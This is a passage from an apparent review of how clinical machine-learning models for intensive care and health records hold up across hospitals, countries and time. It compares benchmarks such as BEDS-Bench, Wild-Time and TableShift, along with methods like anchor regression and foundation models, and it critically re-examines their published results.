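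They proposed adjusting the models separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. On the pooled test patients, this reduced the average error in the worse of the two groups from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for logistic regression, and from 2.9 to 2.6 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the benefit shrank for all three types of model they tested, and for XGBoost the adjustment did more harm than good. A benchmark that reports only a pooled score could therefore rank two methods in the wrong order.

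### Why the gaps are usually small

Small samples make real differences hard to detect. At the death rate in the 48-hour task, a hospital would need about 6,800 patients to measure an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.01, but the largest hospitals in that task have around 1,200. A drop of 0.018, the median that Singh and colleagues found, would be too small to detect at any single hospital. Comparing two models on the same patients helps, because chance affects both results in a similar way. Spathis and Hyland suggest this as an improvement to their own analysis.

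Sample size can't explain the result for the South, where the test region had more than 10,000 patients. A more likely reason is how the domains were defined. Each region mixes many hospitals, and the differences between them partly cancel out. The training regions also contain many hospitals, so the training data probably includes most kinds of hospital.

Regions that look the same by AUROC could still need different calibration, because AUROC is largely insensitive to differences in death rates. Death rates ranged from 9.4% to 14.4% across regions, too large a difference to be chance with thousands of patients in each. The ratios of actual to expected deaths that Johnson and colleagues found at individual hospitals also suggest that calibration may need to differ.

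Spathis and Hyland offer two further explanations. The hospitals' data were extensively harmonised when the database was built, and the hospitals may have been more alike than US hospitals in general because they all belonged to the same monitoring programme. Both are plausible, but harmonisation didn't remove the differences in inputs that Singh and colleagues detected between every pair of hospitals.

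The other explanation is that the relation between vital signs and death may hardly change between hospitals, since very low blood pressure and falling consciousness are dangerous at any of them. Spathis and Hyland expect larger differences for outcomes that depend on how a hospital is run, such as length of stay. The readmission results fit this idea, since readmission depends partly on when hospitals discharge patients, and diagnosis codes depend on how staff record them.

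The task seems the most likely reason for the small gaps, but the evidence is thin. Hu and colleagues changed the outcome and the inputs at the same time, so the large gap could come from either. Predicting readmission from vital signs and death from codes, with the same regions and patients, would separate their effects.

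## Tests between intensive care databases and countries

If the hospitals in eICU are too similar for a hard test, researchers can train a model in one country and test it in another. There are now at least ten public intensive care databases from three continents. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) combined nine of them in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. The tenth, SafeICU, comes from Devadiga, Singh and colleagues, in *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*.

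| Database | Source | Years | Patients | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | US, one Boston hospital | 2001–2012 | 46,520 | PhysioNet |
| MIMIC-IV | US, same hospital | 2008–2022 | 65,204 | PhysioNet |
| eICU | US, 208 hospitals | 2014–2015 | 139,367 | PhysioNet |
| NWICU | US, 12 hospitals around Chicago | 2020–2022 | 22,969 | PhysioNet |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 stays | PhysioNet, plus the owner's approval |
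| AmsterdamUMCdb | Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 19,993 | Separate request |
| SICdb | Austria | 2013–2021 | 21,403 | PhysioNet, plus the owner's approval |
| PICDB | China, children | 2010–2018 | 12,881 | PhysioNet |
| Zigong | China, suspected infections only | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | PhysioNet |
| SafeICU | India, children | 2015–2024 | 621 in the published analysis | Agreement with the hospital |

(HiRID doesn't show which stays belong to the same patient.)

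The two MIMIC databases overlap from 2008 to 2012, so a developer who trains a model on one and tests it on the other may test it on patients who were also in the training data. Londschien and colleagues avoid this by using only the MIMIC-III data from before the hospital changed its record system in 2008. None of the ten databases comes from Africa or Latin America.

### Adults, children and newborns

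Avati and colleagues built the benchmark BEDS-Bench from MIMIC-III and PICDB. It compares groups of patients deliberately chosen to differ. The model gets data from the first 24 hours of a hospital admission that lasted at least 30 hours. It predicts whether the patient will die in hospital, stay more than three further days, or stay more than seven.

The benchmark divides patients in three ways: into adults, newborns and PICDB's children; into male and female; and into five adult age bands. Avati and colleagues trained seven algorithms, from logistic regression to neural networks, on one group and tested them on others. Within each division, all training sets were the same size. These are the AUROCs for death in hospital:

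| Trained on | Tested on | Range over seven algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Adults | 0.65–0.78 |
| Adults | Children | 0.31–0.69 |
| Adults | Newborns | 0.12–0.95 |
| Children | Children | 0.75–0.83 |
| Children | Adults | 0.43–0.50 |
| Male | Male | 0.72–0.82 |
| Male | Female | 0.72–0.82 |
| Aged 15–50 | Aged 15–50 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Aged 15–50 | Aged over 80 | 0.59–0.67 |

Models trained on male patients did equally well on female patients. Both groups include MIMIC's newborns, who rarely die, which makes the ranking easier than it is among adults alone. The drop for patients over 80 is harder to interpret, because death may be harder to predict in very old patients and the published results include no model trained on that age group for comparison.

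The failure on children is clear. The test set contains about 150 children who died, enough to rule out chance as the reason for an AUROC of 0.31, and models trained on children did well. But the hospital, the country and the coding system changed along with age. Six of the seven algorithms mostly used yes/no marks for whether a code appeared in the record, without the measured values. Models with these inputs depend heavily on which tests and drugs staff order, and on how well the Chinese codes map to the American ones.

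BEDS-Bench has two metrics besides AUROC. The expected calibration error sorts patients into bands $B_k$ by predicted risk and compares predictions $\hat y_i$ with outcomes $y_i$ in each band:

$$\text{ECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\Big|\sum_{i\in B_k}(y_i-\hat y_i)\Big|$$

The published values look wrong. A model that gave every adult the average risk of 13.3% would have an error of 0, yet logistic regression, tested on the kind of patients it was trained on, has an error of 0.201. The values are close to what one would get by skipping the bands and averaging the absolute error for each patient. If a model predicts the average death rate p for everyone, that average is 2p(1 − p):

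| Trained and tested on | Death rate | 2p(1 − p) | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 13.3% | 0.23 | 0.18–0.22 |
| Children | 6.0% | 0.11 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Newborns | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.01–0.03 for six of the seven algorithms |

If this happened, the values partly reflect how common death is and are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that every model loses calibration under a shift.

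The third metric is the probability that a model is less confident about a random unfamiliar patient than about a random familiar one. A prediction near 50% counts as unconfident, which is misleading when few patients die. If a model usually predicts risks of 5% to 20%, a prediction of 45% counts as unconfident, but a doctor would take it to mean a high risk of death. Avati and colleagues recognise this problem and give more weight to the other two metrics. They also point out that a model has no reason to be less confident about women if it predicts equally well for them.

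### Is an adult-to-newborn test useful?

No hospital would use a model trained only on adults to predict deaths among newborns, so this comparison would not meet the WILDS requirement for a realistic split between training and test data. Avati and colleagues concede that it may be unreasonable to expect a model to generalise so far, but they argue that any reasonably safe model should still show some robustness when the input is obviously unfamiliar, for example by doing no worse than guessing.

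This is a fair argument for testing whether a model can recognise patients it should not be used on, but a hospital can exclude newborns with a simple age check, and a model that ranks newborns slightly better than chance is still useless for them. The test also has too few deaths to compare algorithms. About 38 of the 7,651 newborns died, which leaves about eight deaths in the test set. At a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error would be about 0.09.

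### Transfer between four databases

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) ran a more realistic test on 311,400 adult stays, after exclusions, from AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV. They predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, and the onset of acute kidney injury or sepsis within the next six hours. The inputs were age, sex, height, weight and 48 measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, but not drugs or other treatments.

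These are the AUROCs for kidney injury with a recurrent neural network:

| Trained on | Amsterdam | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| HiRID | 0.704 | 0.826 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| The three other databases | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |

The journal version, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (2024), reports drops of up to 0.200, but some in this table are larger. On MIMIC-IV patients, for example, the HiRID model scored 0.235 lower than the model trained on MIMIC-IV. Transfer between two databases can also work well in only one direction. The MIMIC-IV model did as well in Amsterdam as Amsterdam's own model, but the Amsterdam model did much worse on MIMIC-IV.

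For sepsis, the model trained on eICU scored 0.741 on eICU patients and 0.764 on MIMIC-IV patients. Its score was higher on the new database, but still below the 0.816 that a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored on the same database. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend also training a reference model on the new database if it has enough patients, as in WILDS.

They also tested whether pooling several databases helps. The table averages the AUROCs over the four test databases:

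| Task | Average single-database model | Best single-database model | Three other databases pooled | Trained on the test database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Kidney injury | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Sepsis | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Training on pooled databases did about as well overall as training on the best single one. It did better for sepsis on all four databases and worse for kidney injury on all four. With pooling, developers don't have to pick the best single source, which they can't do without labelled data from the new hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues attribute the small gaps within eICU to the variety of hospitals in its training data. But pooled models often overestimated risk, so they would need recalibration.

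Some of the gaps may come from the labels. HiRID has little or no data on cultures, and eICU's culture data are unreliable, so the sepsis label relied on antibiotics alone for those two databases. Rockenschaub and colleagues also dropped 80 of eICU's 208 hospitals from the sepsis task because they had no recorded cases. The kidney injury label uses urine output, which HiRID records as a rate, while the other databases record volumes from which the rate has to be calculated.

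### Specialised methods on the same data

Rockenschaub and colleagues used DomainBed's code to compare ERM with five specialised methods. Four appeared in earlier sections; the fifth, Fishr, penalises differences between domains in the variance of the gradients. The table averages AUROCs over the four held-out databases:

| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
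| Group DRO | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| CORAL | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MLDG | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| VREx | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Fishr | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

No method consistently beat ERM. Group DRO was significantly better in two of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse, but the threshold was p < 0.1, and with 60 comparisons in total a few would pass it by chance. VREx had the largest single gain over ERM, from 0.683 to 0.754 for kidney injury on HiRID, but on the same task it scored between 0.05 and 0.15 lower than ERM on each of the other databases.

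Unlike the tests on eICU regions, this one had a real gap for the methods to close, so the null result is more informative. It is still not decisive for the methods with a penalty, because the search for CORAL, VREx and Fishr sampled penalty weights only between 100 and 10,000, whereas tiny weights had worked best on the eICU regions. A wider search might have brought VREx and Fishr up to ERM's level, but this is no reason to expect them to beat it.

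### A larger harmonised dataset

Rockenschaub also worked on Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB), a 2023 framework whose lead author is Robin van de Water. It standardises patient selection, data preparation, labels, training and scoring so that teams can compare their results. It supports transfer between databases but has no official split into training and test databases, so each team can still choose an easy or a hard split.

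In *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024) extended this line of work from about 400,000 stays to more than 600,000. They added data from SICdb, PICDB, Zigong and an emergency department, but left out a Russian database because it requires a contract and payment. They also set looser rules for including patients than YAIB, requiring a stay of at least four hours instead of six and allowing gaps between measurements of up to 48 hours instead of 12.

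The dataset has 141 variables. Its main addition is treatments, which YAIB lacks. Clinical experts grouped the databases' drug entries into 28 categories. Antibiotics alone account for 1,173 entries. For the most important drugs, such as those that raise blood pressure, the dataset also gives the dose rate where the records allow it.

Burger and colleagues then trained boosted decision trees, which outperformed neural networks in most comparisons. The table gives AUROCs on the same test patients for a model trained on their own database and one trained on all the others:

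| Test database | Death within 24 hours: own / others | Circulatory failure within 8 hours: own / others | Kidney failure within 48 hours: own / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.973 / 0.956 | 0.956 / 0.945 | 0.898 / 0.880 |
| eICU | 0.958 / 0.922 | 0.960 / 0.952 | 0.856 / 0.822 |
| HiRID | 0.945 / 0.928 | 0.926 / 0.915 | 0.937 / 0.932 |
| Amsterdam | 0.959 / 0.913 | 0.975 / 0.959 | 0.956 / 0.962 |
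| SICdb | 0.888 / 0.844 | 0.916 / 0.888 | 0.908 / 0.900 |
| PICDB | 0.903 / 0.796 | 0.968 / 0.875 | 0.789 / 0.685 |
| Zigong | 0.922 / 0.724 | 0.935 / 0.890 | – |

Among the American and European databases, no gap exceeds 0.05. The Chinese databases have much larger gaps, but country is not the only difference, because PICDB contains only children and Zigong contains only patients with suspected infections.

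For HiRID, the kidney gap is only 0.005, while Rockenschaub and colleagues found 0.143 with pooled training. The later study had more databases, treatment data, a different kind of model and a different kidney label, so we can't tell which of these reduced the gap. But the large drop was not a fixed property of the Swiss hospital.

### How much outside data is worth

Much the same team later built ICareFM, introduced in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (2025). A foundation model is a large model that developers train once and then use for many tasks. According to the paper, earlier intensive care models are tailored to specific conditions or single institutions and need extensive adaptation elsewhere.

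Londschien and colleagues describe its main result as a square-root law: four times as much external data gives about the same improvement as twice as much local data. Suppose that a model trained on 100,000 stays from other hospitals does as well at a new hospital as one trained on 2,000 local patients. (These starting figures are invented.) The law then gives:

| External stays | Equivalent number of local patients |
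|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 400,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,600,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 20,000 |

Replacing local data therefore takes a large amount of external data. The harmonised dataset from 2024 already included nearly every freely available intensive care database, and doubling its size would raise the equivalent number of local patients by only about 41%.

Other teams can't yet easily check this law. The project page of *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* dates the full preprint to 2 April 2026 and lists a one-click download as still in preparation. Londschien and colleagues, who had early access to the data, write that the harmonised dataset will appear "if legally feasible". But their code for features, labels and training is public, and researchers can apply for the original databases.

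### Anchor regression

Londschien and colleagues used the harmonised data to test a different kind of specialised method. They expect causal relations to be stable between hospitals. For example, drugs called vasopressors raise blood pressure in every hospital. Receiving them also predicts death, because doctors give them to very ill patients, but this relation can change with a hospital's treatment policy.

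Anchor regression penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average in some databases and too low in others. For a linear model with coefficients β, and $n_e$ samples from database e, it minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i\beta)^2+(\gamma-1)\,\frac{1}{n_e}\Big(\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i\beta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Let $\bar r_e$ be the average error in database e, and $s_e^2$ the variance of the errors around that average. The formula then simplifies to

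$$\sum_e n_e\big(s_e^2+\gamma\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\big)$$

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ gives more weight to the average error in each database. Here is an invented example with two databases of equal size:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of errors within each database | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| Average error in the two databases | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0 and 0 |
| Objective per patient, γ = 1 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
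| Objective per patient, γ = 4 | 0.130 | 0.105 |

Ordinary regression selects A, and anchor regression with γ = 4 selects B. If a new hospital differs in the same way but three times as strongly, A's average error would be 0.3 and its mean squared error 0.090 + 0.3² = 0.180, while B's mean squared error would stay at 0.105. The theory guarantees this protection only for linear models. Londschien and colleagues also apply the penalty to boosted trees, without the same guarantee.

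The researchers used data from 400,000 patients in nine databases. Before testing, they identified NWICU, PICDB and Zigong as the most dissimilar, because of their patients or missing variables, and kept them out of training for the main results. They tested on each of the other six in turn, using models trained on the remaining five.

Two of the four tasks were to predict a patient's lactate level four hours ahead and creatinine level 24 hours ahead. These labels are laboratory results, which avoids most disagreements over definitions. The other two tasks, predicting circulatory failure and severe kidney injury, are more open to such disagreements. PICDB and Zigong rarely record the blood pressure reading used to define circulatory failure, so Londschien and colleagues had to change its definition for those databases.

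Anchor regression with boosted trees reduced the mean squared error for creatinine by about 3% on PICDB and 1% on NWICU. The linear version reduced it by roughly 1% to 3% on PICDB and Zigong. The area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many alerts are correct, rose by about 4% for kidney injury on PICDB.

These percentages are small, but Londschien and colleagues argue that they matter. They calculated how many local patients a new model would have to be trained on to match each score. On several databases, including Zigong, the best value of γ roughly doubled that number. On PICDB, where the percentage gain was largest, a new model needed fewer than 100 local patients to match even the improved score.

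### Comparison with the earlier null result

Anchor regression's apparent success only partly contradicts the failure of the five methods in the earlier study. Londschien and colleagues report the gains possible when γ suits the test database. A developer without data from that database must choose γ by leaving out one training database at a time. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for the six main databases but too small for the three most dissimilar. In DomainBed's terms, the largest gains depend on test-domain validation, whereas Rockenschaub and colleagues chose their settings on the training databases.

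The gains are also too small for the earlier study to have detected reliably. Its AUROCs often had standard errors of 0.003 to 0.009, and a 1% reduction in squared error may barely change the ranking of patients.

It is also unclear why anchor regression helps. Londschien and colleagues replaced the database label in the penalty with diagnosis codes, and then with each patient's identity, and the linear version could still improve predictions on SICdb, NWICU and PICDB. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, which violates the method's assumptions, so they take this result as a sign that the method is robust to such violations. But part of the benefit may come from general regularisation and have little to do with differences between hospitals. Consistent with this, a tenfold increase in ordinary regularisation lowered the best γ in the linear models by about a factor of ten.

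The null result is therefore still the better guide to what a developer can expect from the methods tested. Anchor regression is a promising exception, but it still needs a reliable way to choose γ.

### Three regimes

The most useful result for a hospital may be how the best strategy changes with the amount of local data. Londschien and colleagues trained models on 25 local patients, then 35, 50 and so on, and compared them with models trained elsewhere. They found three regimes:

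| Local data | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Very few patients | Use the external model unchanged |
| More patients | Refit the external model on local data |
| A large number | Train on local data alone |

To refit a linear model, they start from the external coefficients and penalise large departures from them:

$$\min_\beta\ \sum_{i\in\text{local}}(y_i-x_i\beta)^2+\alpha\,\lVert\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{external}}\rVert^2$$

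A larger α keeps the model closer to the external one and gives the local data less influence. Cross-validation on the local patients sets its value. For boosted trees, the method keeps the structure of each tree and updates only the predictions at its leaves, which requires fewer patients than learning new splits.

For five of the six main databases, the external data was as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and it stopped helping once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. It helped less on SICdb and the three dissimilar databases. On PICDB, it was only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine.

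Burger and colleagues found a similar upper limit on HiRID, where models pretrained on the other databases beat models trained from scratch on up to tens of thousands of HiRID admissions. Few hospitals have that many. Even the largest in the eICU mortality task had only around 1,200 suitable patients, so most hospitals would probably do best to refit an external model. A benchmark that allows no local data can only test external models without refitting.

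### Pretraining, and a test from children to adults

Other recent work also suggests that refitting helps. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) pretrained a model on several pooled databases without outcome labels, then fine-tuned it on a different one to predict death. The fine-tuned model beat those trained only on the new database, particularly with fewer than 5,000 examples. Jang (2025) approaches harmonisation differently in *PULSE-ICU*. The model receives each event with its value, unit and time, so the developer doesn't have to convert the records to a common time grid. Jang fine-tuned it for 18 tasks.

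Devadiga and colleagues tested models between India and the United States using SafeICU, a database from an eight-bed children's unit in New Delhi that records vital signs every 15 seconds. They hid 15% of the readings and trained a model to fill them in from the surrounding ones. A model trained on the children had a median accuracy of 87% on American adults with readings every five minutes, the same as a model trained on adults. The adult model was 74% accurate on the children.

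This looks much better than the transfer from adults to children in BEDS-Bench, but the task here is filling in missing values such as heart rate, rather than predicting an outcome. Heart rate and oxygen saturation also mean nearly the same thing in every hospital, unlike diagnosis codes or the choice of tests.

Devadiga and colleagues also predicted shock eight hours ahead. They trained a model on five-minute data and tested it on readings up to an hour apart, as in a hospital with less equipment. The AUROC for children stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. This is a useful test of a common difference between hospitals, but it doesn't test transfer between children and adults, because they trained and tested the shock models separately for each group. The reported cross-validation results are also identical for both groups, with an AUROC of 0.87 and the same interquartile range. The results are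 very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the adult figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

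## Tests across time and between health systems

A model can also get worse at the hospital where it was trained, because hospitals change. Changes over time may have contributed to the first Epic sepsis model's poor results in Michigan. According to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Epic developed the model on data from 2013 to 2015, while the Michigan evaluation used patients from 2018 and 2019. Tests across time need only one hospital, so they are easier to build than tests between hospitals. More recently, researchers have tested whether models of patients' long-term coded histories work in a new health system.

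### A new record system in Boston

The largest well-documented drop in performance over time came from a change of software. In 2008, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III replaced its intensive care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. If a model trained on CareVue data identifies measurements by these numbers, its heart rate input is missing after the switch.

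Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on 21,877 intensive care stays, with special permission to use the real years of the stays. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. The models predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, which included 181 laboratory and vital-sign items. The items kept their raw numbers in one version, while in another experts had grouped them into 68 clinical concepts, such as heart rate and glucose, with common units.

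| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (recurrent network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The largest drop is the difference between 2003 and the worst later year. For the random forest predicting stays of more than three days, grouping reduced this drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

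Most of the random forest's failure therefore came from how the hospital stored its data, and much less from changes in patients or treatment. The remaining drop of 0.06 may be partly chance, since it comes from the worst of nine comparisons and the data average fewer than 2,000 stays a year.

Retraining every year did not solve the problem quickly, because most of the accumulated data was still in the old format. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Software that grouped items by their written descriptions helped GRU-D and logistic regression somewhat, but not the other two models. The expert grouping worked best, but it is specific to MIMIC, so another hospital would have to make its own.

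Splitting the patients at random hides the failure because it mixes the years. With a random split, Nestor and colleagues' random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on raw items, compared with an average of 0.76 on future years. AUROC can also miss gradual changes. Nestor and colleagues cite a nine-year study of kidney injury by Sharon Davis and others, in which models largely kept their performance but their calibration got worse.

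### Four periods in MIMIC-IV

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used MIMIC-IV stays recorded in MetaVision, which avoids the 2008 change of record system. It divided 38,867 patients into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after admission to intensive care, the model predicted whether a patient would die or develop sepsis within a week, be put on invasive ventilation within a day, or stay more than three further days.

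The study compared a model trained on data from 2008–2010 with reference models trained on each later period. The gap was largest for sepsis, where the old model's AUROC in 2017–2019 was 0.090 lower than the reference model's (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). The gap was also fairly large for long stays, but smaller for death and ventilation.

Training on all the data from 2008 to 2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, depending on the task. The reference model for 2017–2019 was still up to 0.071 ahead, although it had fewer than half as many training patients. For some tasks, then, training on less but more recent data worked better.

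Guo and colleagues also tried IRM, Group DRO, CORAL, MMD and domain-adversarial training, with the periods as domains. In some experiments, they also gave the methods that match feature distributions unlabelled data from between 100 and 1,500 patients from 2017–2019. None of the methods made the models clearly more robust than ERM. A few differences were statistically significant, in both directions, but all were small. As in the eICU regions, validation tended to select penalty weights too small to have much effect, and larger weights did not help. There was a real performance gap to close here, at least for sepsis and long stays, so this result is stronger evidence against the methods than the eICU result.

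They translated the sepsis results into outcomes for 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis. The ward acts on any risk above 10%.

| Training period | Test period | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, adversarial training with unlabelled new patients | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
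| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The old model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did in its own period. The study did not investigate why sepsis predictions deteriorated most. One possibility is that the Sepsis-3 label itself shifted, since it depends partly on doctors' ordering habits.

A newer release of MIMIC-IV extends to 2022. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares heart and respiratory rates in 2008–2010 with those in 2020–2022. It finds small but statistically significant differences in the averages, which it describes as concept drift. But these are changes in the inputs, not evidence of concept shift or worse predictions.

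### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a general benchmark of shifts over time that includes MIMIC-IV alongside yearbook photos, satellite images, news headlines and titles of research papers. The medical part has about 270,000 hospital admissions and two tasks, predicting death in hospital and predicting readmission within 15 days. Models train on data from 2008–2013 and are tested on data from 2014–2019, with only diagnosis and treatment codes as inputs.

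| Method | Test period | Death (AUROC, %) | Readmission (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2008–2013, held-back data | 90.9 | 73.0 |
| ERM | 2014–2019 | 72.9 | 61.3 |
| Group DRO | 2014–2019 | 76.9 | 56.1 |
| CORAL | 2014–2019 | 78.0 | 57.3 |
| IRM | 2014–2019 | 76.2 | 56.5 |
| EWC | 2014–2019 | 62.1 | 66.4 |

EWC (elastic weight consolidation) trains on the periods in order and penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier ones. Yao and colleagues tested 10 alternatives to ERM on these tasks, and every one that beat ERM on one task did worse than ERM on the other. CORAL's lead of 5.1 points on mortality is also unreliable, because ERM's score had a standard deviation of 9.0 points over only three runs. The methods that compare training domains had only two periods to compare.

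An 18-point drop in AUROC for mortality is surprisingly large. Wu, Yao and colleagues, in *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, also split MIMIC-IV at 2014 but found much smaller gaps:

| Model | Death within 90 days (AUROC) | Readmission within 15 days (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on earlier patients | 0.861 | 0.665 |
| IRM | 0.876 | 0.668 |
| DANN | 0.873 | 0.673 |
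| SLDG | 0.899 | 0.690 |
| Reference model trained on later patients | 0.898 | 0.693 |

The coding system may explain part of the difference. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, in the middle of the test period. The model that Wu and colleagues used takes its initial representation of each code from a language model that has processed the code's name, so a new code for a familiar disease may start with a representation similar to the old one's. Wild-Time uses the codes themselves. If this is the reason, much of Wild-Time's drop resembles the one in Boston in 2008. But the two studies also differ in their outcomes and comparisons, so they can't show whether the coding system is responsible.

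Wu and colleagues propose SLDG. Like UdonCare, it groups patients by clinical similarity instead of by hospital or year, and it trains a separate classifier for each group. It closed almost the whole gap, a much better result than any method achieved in the study by Guo and colleagues. But the reported uncertainty comes from resampling the test patients, so it doesn't include variation between training runs, which was very large in Wild-Time.

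### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 15 yes/no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy and health. Three of the health tasks use surveys, and four use hospital records. The table gives the drop in accuracy for tuned boosted trees on the four hospital-record tasks.

| Task | What separates training from test patients | Drop in accuracy (points) | Standard error |
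|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, intensive care patients | Type of insurance | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 | 0.1 |

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including neural networks designed for tables, Group DRO, IRM and CORAL, and gave each 100 tuning trials. None consistently beat boosted trees. The methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap by lowering accuracy on familiar data, without raising it on new data. (Domain generalisation methods could not run on the sepsis task, which has only one training domain.)

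Across all 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in how common the outcome was. This may partly be because the metric is accuracy. Suppose 90% of patients survive in the training group and 84% in the test group. A model that predicts survival for everyone loses six points of accuracy, although it learned nothing that could fail to transfer. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both groups.

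### Why medicine has not adopted either suite

Neither Wild-Time nor TableShift tests whether a clinical model works at a hospital it was not trained on, which a hospital would want to know before buying one. Wild-Time's patient records all come from one hospital, and none of TableShift's clinical splits holds out a hospital. Gardner and colleagues tried splitting the sepsis data by hospital but found no performance gap. Since TableShift accepts only tasks with a significant gap, it splits those data by length of stay instead. Wild-Time also requires a substantial drop in performance. Because both suites, like WILDS, select tasks this way, they cannot show how often a shift does harm.

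The clinical tasks are also too limited. Wild-Time leaves out vital signs and laboratory results, and hospitals assign its diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, too late for a prediction of death in hospital to be useful. TableShift reduces each case to one row of a table and reports accuracy, which doesn't show whether predicted risks are calibrated. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) notes that earlier work on MIMIC-IV covered at most a few outcomes, and examines many more in insurance data.

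### How a model reads coded records

Much of the newer work uses foundation models that read a patient's history as a sequence of codes, in the way a language model reads words. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, describe one called EHR-FM. It would represent an invented patient like this:

| Part of the record | Tokens |
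|---|---|
| Patient | Age 60–69; female |
| First visit | E11 (type 2 diabetes); A10BA02 (metformin) |
| Time between visits | About six months |
| Second visit | I10 (high blood pressure); C09AA05 (ramipril) |
| End | A marker that closes the record |

Each item is one token, and all the codes from one visit share a position in the sequence. During pretraining, the model predicts each token $x_j$ from the ones before it and minimises

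$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

This needs no labels beyond the record itself. To predict a particular disease, the developer adds a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the closing marker, then trains the whole model further on patients whose outcomes are known.

The model learns a separate representation for each code, so it has no learned representation for a code that never occurred in training. Paracetamol may have a single code in American data but hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. Sun and colleagues therefore map the codes to common systems for diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests and drugs. They use official conversion tables first, then matches proposed by a language model, and finally similarity between written descriptions.

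### From Taiwan and the United States to Stanford

The usual outside test for such models is EHRSHOT, a public set of records from 6,739 Stanford patients with 15 prediction tasks. It is a few-shot benchmark that tests domain adaptation with labels, because the developer gets only a small number of labelled local patients. These include 1 to 128 patients with the outcome, and Sun and colleagues add an equal number without it.

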